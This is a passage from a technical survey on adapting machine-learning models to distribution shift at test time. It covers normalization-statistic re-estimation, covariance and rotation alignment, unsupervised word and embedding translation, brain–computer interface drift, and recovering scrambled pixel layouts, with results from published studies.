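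Brightness and contrast changes are close to the ideal case. Adding a constant $b$ to every pixel changes the brightness, and multiplying by a constant $a$ changes the contrast. A filter computes a weighted sum of pixels, so if its response to an image $x$ is $z$, its response to $ax+b$ is $az+bS$, where $S$ is the sum of the filter's weights. The first normalization layer can therefore remove the change completely. This is less exact for real images, partly because pixel values cannot go below black or above white.

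Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, give the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on each ImageNet-C corruption at severity 3. Some of their results are:

| Corruption | Stored statistics | Test-batch statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 46.0% | 64.1% |
| Fog | 46.6% | 62.2% |
| Brightness | 69.6% | 72.1% |
| Elastic distortion | 55.6% | 66.4% |
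| Defocus blur | 38.0% | 37.2% |

Contrast improves the most of these five. Brightness gains little, but the network had lost little on it. Elastic distortion, which warps the image locally, gains 10.8 points even though it changes shapes, so the division between brightness and shape is only a rough guide. The warping may also alter fine texture, which re-estimation can partly correct.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, argue that re-estimation mainly corrects texture and other local image statistics. For example, if greenness is evidence for a frog and every image becomes greener, subtracting the new mean removes the shared increase, so that only unusually green images suggest a frog. In their tests, re-estimation raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 46.9%. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs,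 it lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 60.9%. That drop seems to occur because the test images were prepared differently from the training images, which were randomly altered before the stored statistics were computed. When they altered the test images in the same way while estimating the statistics, accuracy rose to 63.8% on ImageNetV2 but fell to 43.3% on ImageNet-C.

The formula also requires $a$ and $b$ to be the same at every position and in every image. Burns and Steinhardt violated the first requirement by blacking out the edges of CIFAR-10 images, leaving a quarter of the area visible. The black pixels distorted the statistics for the visible part, and re-estimation reduced accuracy from 65.0% to 52.5%.

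Schneider and colleagues broke the second requirement by shuffling all the ImageNet-C corruptions together. Re-estimation then only reduced the error from 61.1% to 60.9%. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) reports that larger batches improved Tent's results on such mixtures, but Tent still did worse than when it adapted to each corruption separately.

### The experiments of 2020

AdaBN, a domain-adaptation method from 2016, recomputed normalization statistics over a whole target dataset. In June 2020, two groups showed how well the same step works on corruption benchmarks.

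Schneider and colleagues changed only the normalization statistics of published ImageNet classifiers. They split the 50,000 images for each corruption and severity into batches of $n$ and adapted to each batch separately. Using all 50,000 images at once reduced ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7% to 62.2% and raised its average accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 architectures tested improved, often by about 10 points of mCE. Adaptation also helped a ResNet-50 that had been trained with AugMix to handle corruptions, reducing its mCE from 65.3% to 51.0%.

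Their results for ResNet-50 show how batch size interacts with the weight on the stored statistics (all figures are mCE, so lower is better):

| Images in the batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| 8 | 71.6% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| 32 | 64.5% | 63.4% | 63.2% |
| 128 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 61.6% |
| 512 | 62.4% | 62.3% | 61.9% |

Adapting to a single image can help, but only if $N$, which sets the weight on the stored statistics, is large. With one image and $N=1$, the network does worse than an unadapted AlexNet. The choice of $N$ matters much less with 32 or more images.

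Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, reached an mCE of 60.28% with their own ResNet-50. Batches of 100 images were enough for most of the gain. Reusing the statistics from the first batch of each corruption for all later batches was only slightly worse. A deployed system could therefore adapt once and then classify each image independently, as long as the shift stays the same.

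Both groups found that the benefit disappears in some networks trained on very large datasets. For one architecture trained on ImageNet, Schneider and colleagues reduced the mCE from 66.6% to 56.7%. When the same architecture was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation reduced the mCE only from 51.7% to 51.6%, and in a larger version it raised the mCE from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues suggest that such large datasets already contain many images resembling the corrupted ones.

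More recent figures for ResNet-50 are similar. Mehrbod and colleagues tested 19 corruption types at severity 5 and found that re-estimation on batches of 128 raised average accuracy from 19.4% to 32.5%. Tent reached 32.6% when they reset it after every batch. Their own method matches 101 percentiles of each channel instead of its mean and variance. In an idealized model, this undoes any increasing function, not only $az+b$. It reached 33.7%, which still leaves about two thirds of the images misclassified. The small gain over re-estimation suggests that, for this network, the mean and variance capture most of what channel-by-channel matching can recover.

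### Networks without batch normalization

Vision transformers usually use layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each input separately and stores no averages that could be replaced. Maharana and colleagues therefore describe methods built around batch normalization as incompatible with vision transformers.

In an undated web post, Keller Jordan shows how to apply the same correction to any network:

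1. Measure the mean $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ of each neuron's input to its activation function on training data.
2. Insert a batch normalization layer after every layer, with $\beta=\mu_s$ and $\gamma=\sigma_s$.
3. Estimate the new layers' statistics on the test data and freeze them.
4. Merge each new layer into the weights of the layer before it, which restores the original architecture.

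Each neuron then has the same mean and standard deviation on the test data as it had in training. Jordan compared networks with and without batch normalization and found that those with similar accuracy on corrupted images gained similar amounts from this correction. He infers that batch normalization has no special relationship with distribution shift, and that its layers are just a convenient place to make the correction. If the network has no batch normalization, the method needs some training data or statistics saved from it.

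Work on transformers supports his inference. *NEO* (Murphy, Danilowski and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average test feature just before a transformer's final classification layer. It does not need the training average, which theory predicts is close to zero in a well-trained network. This raised the accuracy of ViT-Base, a mid-sized vision transformer, from 55.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet-C. Accuracy again improved far more for contrast changes (from 32.6% to 58.2%) than for elastic distortion (from 45.8% to 49.8%).

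Jordan also found no benefit for the largest networks he tried, with or without batch normalization, and calls both methods obsolete at that scale. But Murphy and colleagues still found gains in a transformer with 307 million parameters, so the evidence on size is mixed. The amount and variety of training data may matter more than size.

### A batch with only one class

Re-estimation cannot distinguish a change in a channel's mean caused by a transformation from one caused by an unusual mix of classes in the batch. Suppose a channel has the value −1 for class A and +1 for class B, and the classes are equally common in training. The stored mean is then 0 and the stored variance is 1.

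If a test batch contains only class B, every value is +1, so the batch mean is +1 and subtracting it gives 0 for every image. A batch of only class A has mean −1, so its values also become 0. Re-centring has erased the difference between the classes, although the inputs had not shifted.

Burns and Steinhardt tested this on CIFAR-10-C by adapting a network to subsets of the classes. With a single class, accuracy fell below 50%, but it stayed high when they adapted only the first 21 of the 37 normalization layers. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which many classes share, while later layers respond to features of particular classes. However, adapting only the early layers leaves any shift in the later layers uncorrected.

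*Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) also adapts only part of the network, choosing individual channels. It reports that ordinary re-estimation does very badly on whichever class dominates the batch. Schneider and colleagues advise shuffling the test data so that each batch mixes the classes, but a system that must answer as inputs arrive cannot shuffle them.

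A one-class batch does less harm to the classes it leaves out. Murphy and colleagues adapted ViT-Base to 50 corrupted images of one class and improved accuracy on the other 999 by over 3 points. Presumably the corruption shifted the features of all classes in a similar way, and the one class's own offset was small compared with that shift.

### What mixing gives up

Mixing in the stored statistics limits the damage from an unrepresentative batch, but it also weakens the correction of a real shift. To put numbers on this, let the values of each class in the ±1 example vary normally around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network chooses B when the normalized value is positive. Its error rates in a large batch are:

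| Test batch | Stored mean | Equal mixture | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only class B, no shift | 2.3% | 15.9% | 50.0% |
| Both classes equally, all values shifted by +1 | 25.0% | 8.0% | 2.3% |

The mean has moved from 0 to 1 in both batches, so any rule based only on the mean handles them the same way. The equal mixture gives a result between the best and the worst in each case.

If the classes are balanced, the best weight depends on the size of the shift and the noise in the estimate. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the test and source means, with $w$ still the weight on the source. For $n$ independent values, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

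$$w^2\delta^2+(1-w)^2\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}.$$

This is smallest when $N=\sigma_t^2/\delta^2$. A shift of half a standard deviation gives $N=4$ and a shift of a quarter gives $N=16$, so smaller shifts justify giving more weight to the stored statistics. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to skewed data. In practice, $\delta$ differs between channels and is unknown beforehand. Schneider and colleagues chose one $N$ for the whole network using ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions, so their choice depends on those corruptions being representative.

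Mixing source and test statistics in a fixed proportion is simpler, but the best proportion may not carry over between systems. *SPeaR* (2026) tested five weights on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and an equal mixture gave the lowest error at every batch size from 4 to 256. In Schneider and colleagues' ImageNet-C results for batches of 4, an equal mixture gave an mCE of 74.7%, compared with 67.5% when the source statistics had 80% of the weight. The two experiments used different data, and *SPeaR* also corrects the network in other ways.

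Other methods change the weight on the source statistics during deployment. *Skeleton-Guided Progressive Test-Time Adaptation for Thin Curvilinear Structures* (2026) sets this weight to $\tau/(\tau+\sqrt n)$ after $n$ test images, where $\tau$ is a constant. It also trains $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which at first still suit the source statistics, so replacing those statistics at once could destabilize early predictions. A fixed mixture that favors the source statistics would limit adaptation later. The drawback of the schedule is that the source weight keeps falling as $n$ rises, even if adaptation is going badly.

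Maharana and colleagues describe several other variants. MixNorm combines the statistics of one image and an altered copy of it with a running average over earlier test images. It works with any batch size, but its averaging rate is fixed and doesn't adjust to changes in the distribution. Another method weights each layer separately according to how strongly the shift seems to affect it, so the correction depends on that estimate. NOTE, a method for correlated streams, computes statistics from individual images to depend less on the rest of the batch.

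## Aligning whole feature distributions

Matching each channel's mean and variance cannot undo a transformation that mixes channels. To correct for mixing, a system can treat the features of many inputs (the numbers the network computes just before its final classification layer) as a cloud of points. It then adjusts the target cloud to match the shape of the source cloud. This only makes sense if the target cloud would have had that shape without the transformation.

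### Whitening and recolouring

Covariance alignment, often known as CORAL, matches the mean and the full covariance matrix. Let the target features have mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$, and the source features $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_s$. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract $\mu_t$ from each target feature vector $z$.
2. Multiply by $\Sigma_t^{-1/2}$. This "whitens" the cloud: every direction now has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
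3. Multiply by $\Sigma_s^{1/2}$, which "recolours" the cloud with the source covariance.
4. Add $\mu_s$.

Together, these give

$$z'=\Sigma_s^{1/2}\,\Sigma_t^{-1/2}(z-\mu_t)+\mu_s.$$

For a two-dimensional example, let both means be zero and let

$$\Sigma_s=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix},\quad \Sigma_t^{-1/2}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

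Suppose the shift multiplied every feature vector by the first of these matrices:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0.5&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-2\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The shift turns the original vector $(2,1)$ into $(3,3)$. Whitening maps this to $(1,1)$, and recolouring doubles the first coordinate, which recovers $(2,1)$. Rescaling each coordinate separately would have given about $(2.7,1.3)$ and left a correlation of 0.8 between the coordinates.

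If the shift was $A_2$ instead, the target covariance is the same, but $(2,1)$ becomes $(-1,1)$ and the method returns $(-2,1)$. The two matrices differ by a 90-degree rotation of the whitened data, which leaves the covariance unchanged. The formula assumes that no such rotation took place.

### Correlation alignment without the source data

Many deployed systems have no record of $\Sigma_s$. You, Lu and Huang (2025), in *Test-time Correlation Alignment*, estimate it from the test features on which the network is most certain. Their method, LinearTCA, keeps the $k$ features whose predicted probabilities are closest to all-or-nothing, uses their mean and covariance in place of the source's, and fits a linear map that aligns all the test features with them. The network's weights do not change. A second version, LinearTCA+, applies the same correction after another method has adapted the network.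 Some of their accuracies are:

| Network and data | No adaptation | Test-batch statistics | LinearTCA | Best earlier method | LinearTCA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10-C | 50.8% | 73.7% | 61.0% | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 32.1% | 19.3% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10-C | 71.5% | – | 77.3% | 74.6% | 79.6% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-C | 39.8% | – | 41.4% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

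On the two ResNets, re-estimating the normalization statistics beats LinearTCA by more than 12 points. Re-estimation corrects every normalization layer, whereas LinearTCA corrects only the final features, by which point the damage may no longer be linear. LinearTCA does better on the vision transformer, which has no batch normalization to re-estimate. It is also fast, adding an average of 0.07 seconds to a run on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 9.2 seconds for Tent. On OfficeHome, a collection of everyday objects in photographs, artworks and clip art, it raised CLIP's accuracy from 80.3% to 83.8%.

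The lack of source data does not seem to be the main limit on accuracy. On PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, LinearTCA raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.6%, and using the real source statistics raised it only to 84.2%. Replacing the linear map with a small neural network gave 84.7%.

The method may not restore the source covariance. On OfficeHome it worked best with $k=10$, but a covariance matrix estimated from ten vectors has rank at most nine, and a ResNet-18 has 512 final features. An exact match would flatten the feature cloud in all the other directions. You et al. fit the map by gradient descent, which presumably stops well short of an exact match. Some of the gain may come from moving uncertain features towards confident ones. The confident features have also been transformed, so they can't be used to detect a rotation of the whole cloud.

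### Finding the missing rotation

Once the covariances match, the remaining unknown is a rotation or reflection $W$. With known pairs $(x_i,y_i)$ of corresponding points, finding it is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has an exact solution:

$$\min_{W^{\top}W=I}\ \sum_i\|Wx_i-y_i\|^2,\qquad W=UV^{\top},\quad\text{where } USV^{\top}=\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}.$$

The second equation is a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes, and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). The solution keeps the rotations and drops the stretch.

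Without pairs, a system has to use features of the cloud's shape that covariance misses, such as clusters or a long tail on one side. *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations* searches for the rotation that minimizes the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares similarities within each cloud with similarities between the clouds:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y).$$

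Here $k$ is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. The search can get stuck at a local optimum, so the paper suggests starting from several random rotations and keeping the best result. Even the best result may be an "anti-alignment", in which the clouds coincide but the classes are swapped. A few labelled target inputs can rule that out.

Adversarial matching replaces the fixed formula with a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish mapped points from real points of the other cloud. The map learns to make the two sets indistinguishable.

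Optimal transport looks for a pairing of the points as well as a rotation. It alternates between choosing the pairing with the smallest total squared distance under the current rotation and using Procrustes to find the best rotation for that pairing. A variant, Gromov–Wasserstein matching, compares only distances within each cloud, which rotation doesn't change. If three points in one cloud form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, it looks for three points in the other cloud that form a triangle with the same side lengths.

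### Translating words without a dictionary

Unsupervised word translation is the best-studied test of these ideas. A word embedding assigns similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts. English and Spanish embeddings are learned from separate texts and have unrelated coordinates, but "cat" is near "dog" in English and *gato* is near *perro* in Spanish. If the two sets of vectors have the same shape, a rotation should map English words onto their Spanish translations.

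Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, tested this on 300-dimensional word embeddings trained on Wikipedia. They first learned a nearly orthogonal map by adversarial matching on the 50,000 most frequent words. They then used pairs of frequent words that were each other's nearest neighbours under this map as a dictionary, and solved the Procrustes problem to get a better map. They also corrected for "hubs", words whose vectors are close to many others and so turn up as false translations.

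The adversarial map alone translated 69.8% of test words correctly from English to Spanish. The hub correction raised this to 75.7%, and refinement raised it to 81.7%. A map learned from a dictionary of 5,000 words reached 81.4%. The gap was wider for more distant languages. From English to Chinese, the unsupervised method reached 32.5% and the dictionary-based map 42.7%. Matching only the first two moments of the clouds did not work. The paper attributes this to the method's use of global statistics alone.

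Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on more languages. They compared it with a Procrustes map that used words spelled identically in both languages as anchors:

| Language pair | No anchors | Identical words as anchors |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
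| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

The source text and training algorithm mattered as well as the choice of language. English–Spanish accuracy fell to nearly zero when the two sets of embeddings came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents. It also fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when the Spanish embeddings were trained with a different algorithm.

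These failures can happen even when the clouds contain the necessary evidence. With about one random seed in ten, the method did roughly as well on Estonian, Finnish and Greek as on Turkish, so the search usually missed evidence that was there. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo et al., 2020) traces 0% accuracy on pairs such as English–Japanese to a first map too poor for refinement to improve. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) reports that optimal transport did significantly better than adversarial training, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a later method that aligns English and Finnish consistently.

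The shape of the distributions still matters. Søgaard and colleagues linked each word to its nearest neighbours and compared the resulting networks in the two languages. Even for English and German, the networks did not match exactly. A measure of their difference had an absolute correlation of about 0.89 with translation accuracy, although this covers only eight language pairs. The measure also requires known translations, so a system without a dictionary could not use it to predict whether alignment would work.

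### Translating between text-embedding models

Text-embedding models turn passages into vectors, mostly for search. Two models give the same passage unrelated vectors, much as if one model's outputs had been rewired. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced vec2vec, which learns to translate between such models' vectors without any passage that both models have embedded. They trained it on two non-overlapping sets of a million passages, one for each model, from the same collection of search questions and Wikipedia answers.

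Vec2vec translates vectors between two models through a shared representation, and it combines adversarial matching with three requirements. Converting a vector to the shared representation and back must return the original, and so must translating it to the other model and back. Translation must also preserve the similarities between vectors. Removing either of the last two requirements reduced accuracy on one pair of models from 91% to 0%. In the full tests, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair. Some of the easier pairs share an architecture and already matched almost perfectly without translation.

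The translator was less reliable on unfamiliar text. When Jha and colleagues tested it on medical records, its accuracy in translating between models with different architectures ranged from 1% to 60%. For translations to or from CLIP, which learned partly from images, accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data, and rose from 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the models to 81% with 50,000.

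A much simpler method does as well on the main test. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, starts from the conjecture that the translation is close to a rotation:

1. Group each model's vectors into 20 clusters, which should correspond to recurring subjects in the text.
2. Compute the similarities between cluster centres within each model, and find the way of pairing the clusters that makes the two tables of similarities agree best.
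3. Repeat this 30 times with different clusters. Describe every vector by its similarity to the paired centres, and use these descriptions to match each vector with the average of several similar ones from the other model.
4. Solve the Procrustes problem for these approximate pairs, then re-match and solve again until the map settles.

The method reached 96% to 100% accuracy with 60,000 passages and took under ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. Optimal transport between individual vectors had failed almost completely on models with different architectures. Dar attributes the difference to having a few stable landmarks instead of thousands of points with no exact counterparts. For one pair of models, the method occasionally settled on a worse map, with about 90% accuracy.

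Both experiments drew the two clouds from the same collection of text, which is the favourable case. The medical test only applied an already trained translator to new data, so it does not show whether vec2vec could learn from two different collections. *SOTAlign* (2026) gives some evidence on this. It aligned image and text embeddings using 10,000 known pairs and a much larger unpaired set, and the unpaired data helped less the further it was from the paired data (a correlation of −0.76). Even replacing the unpaired data with random vectors did little harm, because the pairs still constrained the map.

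### Brain–computer interfaces

Intracortical brain–computer interfaces have long had this problem. Electrodes in the brain record groups of neurons, and a decoder turns their activity into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. According to *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time*, the electrodes can start picking up different signals within days or even a few hours, partly because they shift slightly against the tissue. Recalibrating the decoder on new data restores its accuracy but interrupts normal use.

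Alignment offers a way to keep the old decoder. Neurons that control movement tend to vary together, so a few shared patterns $u$ account for much of their activity. A simple model of the recordings on day $d$ is

$$r_d = C_d\,u+\text{noise},$$

where the matrix $C_d$ depends on which neurons the electrodes happen to record. If the cloud of $u$ values has the same shape every day, the system can look for a map from $r_d$ to the patterns of the first day and pass the result to the unchanged decoder. *Neural Decoding for Intracortical Brain–Computer Interfaces* describes two main approaches: aligning the low-dimensional patterns and aligning the data distributions, as adversarial methods do.

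The patterns can last for years. Bashford, Rosenthal and colleagues (2024), in *Neural subspaces of imagined movements in parietal cortex remain stable*, followed two people for 1,106 and 871 days as they repeatedly imagined reaching from a central point towards targets. They aligned the low-dimensional activity from different days and found it stable. However, they used canonical correlation analysis, which finds directions in two datasets whose values rise and fall together. This method requires knowing which sample in one dataset corresponds to which in the other, so the result supports the assumption of a stable shape but does not show that a system could find the alignment without anchors.

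Different animals also share some of this structure. *Conserved structures of neural activity in sensorimotor cortex of freely moving rats* (Melbaum, Russo and colleagues, 2022) uses it to decode neural activity across rats. *From monkeys to humans* aligns a person's brain activity with a monkey's so that the person can use a muscle-activity decoder trained on the monkey.

### When behaviour or class proportions change

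The distribution of brain activity also depends on what the user is doing. Suppose a user makes equally many horizontal and vertical cursor movements on the first day, all at the same speed. On a later day, each intended movement still produces the same recorded activity, but the user is scrolling through a wide table and 90% of the movements are horizontal. Covariance alignment shrinks the horizontal direction by a factor of $\sqrt{0.5/0.9}\approx0.75$ and stretches the vertical one by $\sqrt{0.5/0.1}\approx2.24$, so vertical movements now come out three times as fast as horizontal ones.

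Matching the full distribution can do worse. Let the directions have these frequencies:

| | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Later day | 10% | 40% | 30% | 20% |

The later cloud is exactly the first one rotated by a quarter turn. An alignment method that finds the best rotation will turn it back, so the two clouds will match perfectly, but every command will be wrong. For example, the cursor will go right whenever the user means up.

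*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* lists changing behaviour among the causes of drift. It recalibrates the decoder with a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state, such as the target a user is aiming for, from a sequence of observations. The order of movements can provide evidence that is missing from the feature distribution alone.

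Classifiers have the same problem when class proportions change. Suppose an alignment makes the source and target clouds identical, so that a two-class classifier assigns the same share $r$ of each to class B. If the true shares are $p_s$ and $p_t$, its source error $R_s$ is at least $|r-p_s|$ and its target error $R_t$ is at least $|r-p_t|$. Therefore

$$R_s+R_t\ \ge\ |p_s-p_t|.$$

If class B makes up half of the source data and 90% of the target data, a classifier that is perfect on the source must misclassify at least 40% of the aligned target inputs. A system that knew the target proportions could reweight the source feature distribution before matching. But estimating those proportions without labels usually requires each class to look the same in the source and target data, and the transformation has changed how the classes look.

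## Recovering scrambled pixels and rewired sensors

Suppose someone crosses a camera's wires at random, so that every image arrives with its pixels in the same wrong order. The result looks like noise, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than $10^{1900}$ possible orders. A system can still often undo the shuffle using only unlabelled images, because the shuffle moves each pixel's values to a new place without changing how they vary with the values of other pixels.

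A fixed shuffle is invertible, so it also preserves the information about the label. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained networks from scratch on shuffled CIFAR-10 images. A fully connected network, which gives neighbouring pixels no special role, reached 59.3% accuracy with or without the shuffle. A convolutional network fell from 88.9% to 57.3%, because its small filters detect patterns among adjacent pixels, and the shuffle breaks up those patterns.

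### A line of four pixels

Take a line of four pixels in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.8, pixels two apart 0.64, and pixels three apart 0.51. After a shuffle, wires A, B, C and D carry these pixels in an unknown order. From many images, a system estimates the following correlations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.64 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
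| C | 0.80 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.64 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1 |

The pairs with a correlation of 0.80 are A–C, A–D and B–D. These must be the neighbours, so the order is either C, A, D, B or the reverse, B, D, A, C. The other 22 orders do not fit. If the system has kept each pixel's average brightness from training, and one end of the line is usually brighter than the other, it can tell which of the two orders is correct.

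If the unknown matrix is arbitrary, covariances leave a continuous family of rotations undetermined. They narrow down a shuffle much further, because there are only finitely many shuffles and very few of them match the covariances.

### Recovering the layout of an image

In 2007, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, used correlations to recover the layout of images with up to about a thousand pixels. Their method has five steps:

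1. Compute the correlation $\rho_{ij}$ between every two pixels, leaving out pixels that hardly vary.
2. Turn each correlation into a distance, $D_{ij}=\sqrt{-\log|\rho_{ij}|}$.
3. Link each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, and measure the distance between any two pixels along the shortest path of links.
4. Place the pixels on a plane so that their straight-line distances match these path distances as closely as possible.
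5. Average nearby values to fill in a regular grid.

Steps 3 and 4 are an existing algorithm called Isomap. In the four-pixel line, the formula in step 2 gives distances of 0.47, 0.67 and 0.82 for pixels one, two and three apart, so the larger distances are too short. Adding up the links between neighbours along each path corrects this, giving 0.47, 0.94 and 1.42, which are in the right proportion.

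The formula uses the absolute value of the correlation because nearby pixels on opposite sides of an edge can vary in opposite directions. Because the border pixels in MNIST are nearly always blank and hardly vary, the algorithm pulled them all together and folded the layout onto itself.

Le Roux and colleagues tested the method on photographs of objects, reduced to 27 by 27 pixels. With 10 images, the recovered positions had a root-mean-square error of 9.25 pixels after the best rotation, scaling and mirroring. The error was 1.68 pixels with 100 images and 1.13 with 2,000.

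So few images can single out one order among so many because the number of examples needed to choose among $N$ possibilities grows roughly with $\log N$, and for 400 pixels $\log N$ is only about 2,000. Each image also provides evidence about all 79,800 pairs of pixels, far more than a single score for the whole order would provide.

Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, needed even fewer images per pixel. They shuffled the pixels of artificial 50-by-50 pictures of overlapping discs and recovered the layout with t-SNE, an algorithm that prioritizes preserving short distances. With 157 pictures, the recovered distances between pixels had a correlation above 0.9 with the true ones, although there are over three million pairs of pixels. With so little data, most weak correlations between pixel values are unreliable, but the strong ones between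 close neighbours are reliable, and overlapping neighbourhoods are enough to piece the layout together.

The layout they learned from the discs also unscrambled photographs of landscapes, faces and animals that had been shuffled the same way. They judged this by eye, but the result suggests that a system could learn its wiring from one kind of image and use it for another.

### Smoothness as a proxy loss

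A system can also search for the order that makes images smoothest. Dao, Sohoni and colleagues (2021), in *Kaleidoscope*, minimized the total variation of the rearranged images $x$,

$$\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{\big(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}\big)^2+\big(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}\big)^2},$$

which adds up the differences between each pixel and its neighbours below and to the right. For the four-pixel line, it is simpler to use squared differences. If each pixel has variance 1, the expected squared difference between two pixels is $2(1-\rho)$. The total for adjacent pixels is 1.2 in the correct order and 2.4 in the order A, B, C, D.

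Gradient descent cannot directly learn an order of pixels, because an order cannot change gradually. Dao and colleagues therefore built the rearrangement from layers of pairwise swaps and learned a probability for each swap. During training, they pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1 until a single order remained.

A ResNet-18 trained on shuffled CIFAR-10 images that had been unscrambled with this method reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 94.9% on images that had never been shuffled. The same network reached 73.7% without unscrambling, and 84.4% when it learned an unrestricted matrix in front of its first layer.

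The shuffle reversed the binary digits of each row and column number, so that row 1 (00001) became row 16 (10000). This moves neighbouring pixels far apart, but in a very regular pattern, so the experiment does not show that the method would find an arbitrary shuffle.

### Learning what a shift looks like

Correlations no longer show which pixels are neighbours if each wire carries a weighted sum of many pixels. A system can instead use the fact that shifting an image slightly to one side usually produces another plausible image.

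Pankov (2011), in *Learning image transformations without training examples*, showed that an algorithm can discover such movements without knowing where any pixel is. The algorithm starts with a random rearrangement of pixels and looks for pairs of images where the rearrangement nearly turns one into the other. It then swaps pixels in the rearrangement to improve the match, looks for better pairs, and repeats. From 30,000 black-and-white pictures of triangles, it learned about fifty approximately distribution-preserving maps, all roughly combinations of shifts, rotations and stretches. Because the algorithm never uses pixel positions, shuffling the pixels of every picture in the same way would make no difference to it.

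Efe and Ozakin (2026), in *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery*, use learned shifts to restore the images themselves. They assume that the received data are $x=Mf$, where $f$ is a hidden signal on a line or a grid and $M$ is an unknown linear map, such as a shuffle, that loses no information about $f$. They also assume that the signal has the same statistics everywhere and that each value depends mainly on nearby values.

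The network computes the restored value at grid position $t=(t_1,t_2)$ as

$$y(t)=w^{\top}R(t)^{-1}E\,x,\qquad R(t)=\exp(t_1L_1+t_2L_2).$$

Here $E$ is a linear map that can change the number of dimensions, and $R(t)$ is a matrix that has the same effect on the scrambled data as moving the picture by $t$. The filter $w$ reads the value at one point, so the network reads the whole picture by moving it one step at a time and applying the same filter each time. The matrices $L_1$ and $L_2$ commute because moving right and then down is the same as moving down and then right.

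Training adjusts $E$, $L_1$, $L_2$ and $w$ to minimize a sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{\frac1P\sum_{l=1}^{P}D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_Y\,\|\,p_{Y^{(l)}}\big)}_{\text{stationarity}}+\alpha\underbrace{\Big[\sum_n h(Y_n)-h(Y)\Big]}_{\text{resolution}}+\beta\underbrace{\big[-h(Y)\big]}_{\text{information}}.$$

$Y$ is the restored picture, $Y_n$ is one of its pixels, $P$ is the number of axes (two for an image), and $h$ measures how spread out the values are across the dataset.

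The stationarity term compares the distribution of restored pictures with their distribution after shifting them one step along each axis. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. If they are identical and shifts are the only transformations that preserve the output's distribution, the output must be a copy of the hidden signal with the same blur at every point.

The resolution term measures how strongly the output pixels depend on one another. A wide blur mixes the same hidden values into many output pixels, so lowering this term narrows the blur. Some dependence always remains, because neighbouring outputs come from nearly the same calculation.

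The information term rewards varied outputs, which stops the network from giving almost the same value everywhere. It also evens out the blur's strength across coarse and fine detail. Efe and Ozakin prove, for a simplified one-dimensional case, that a blur must be a single point if it is narrow enough and equally strong at every level of detail. The recovered signal is then sharp, though its scale and starting position may differ from the original.

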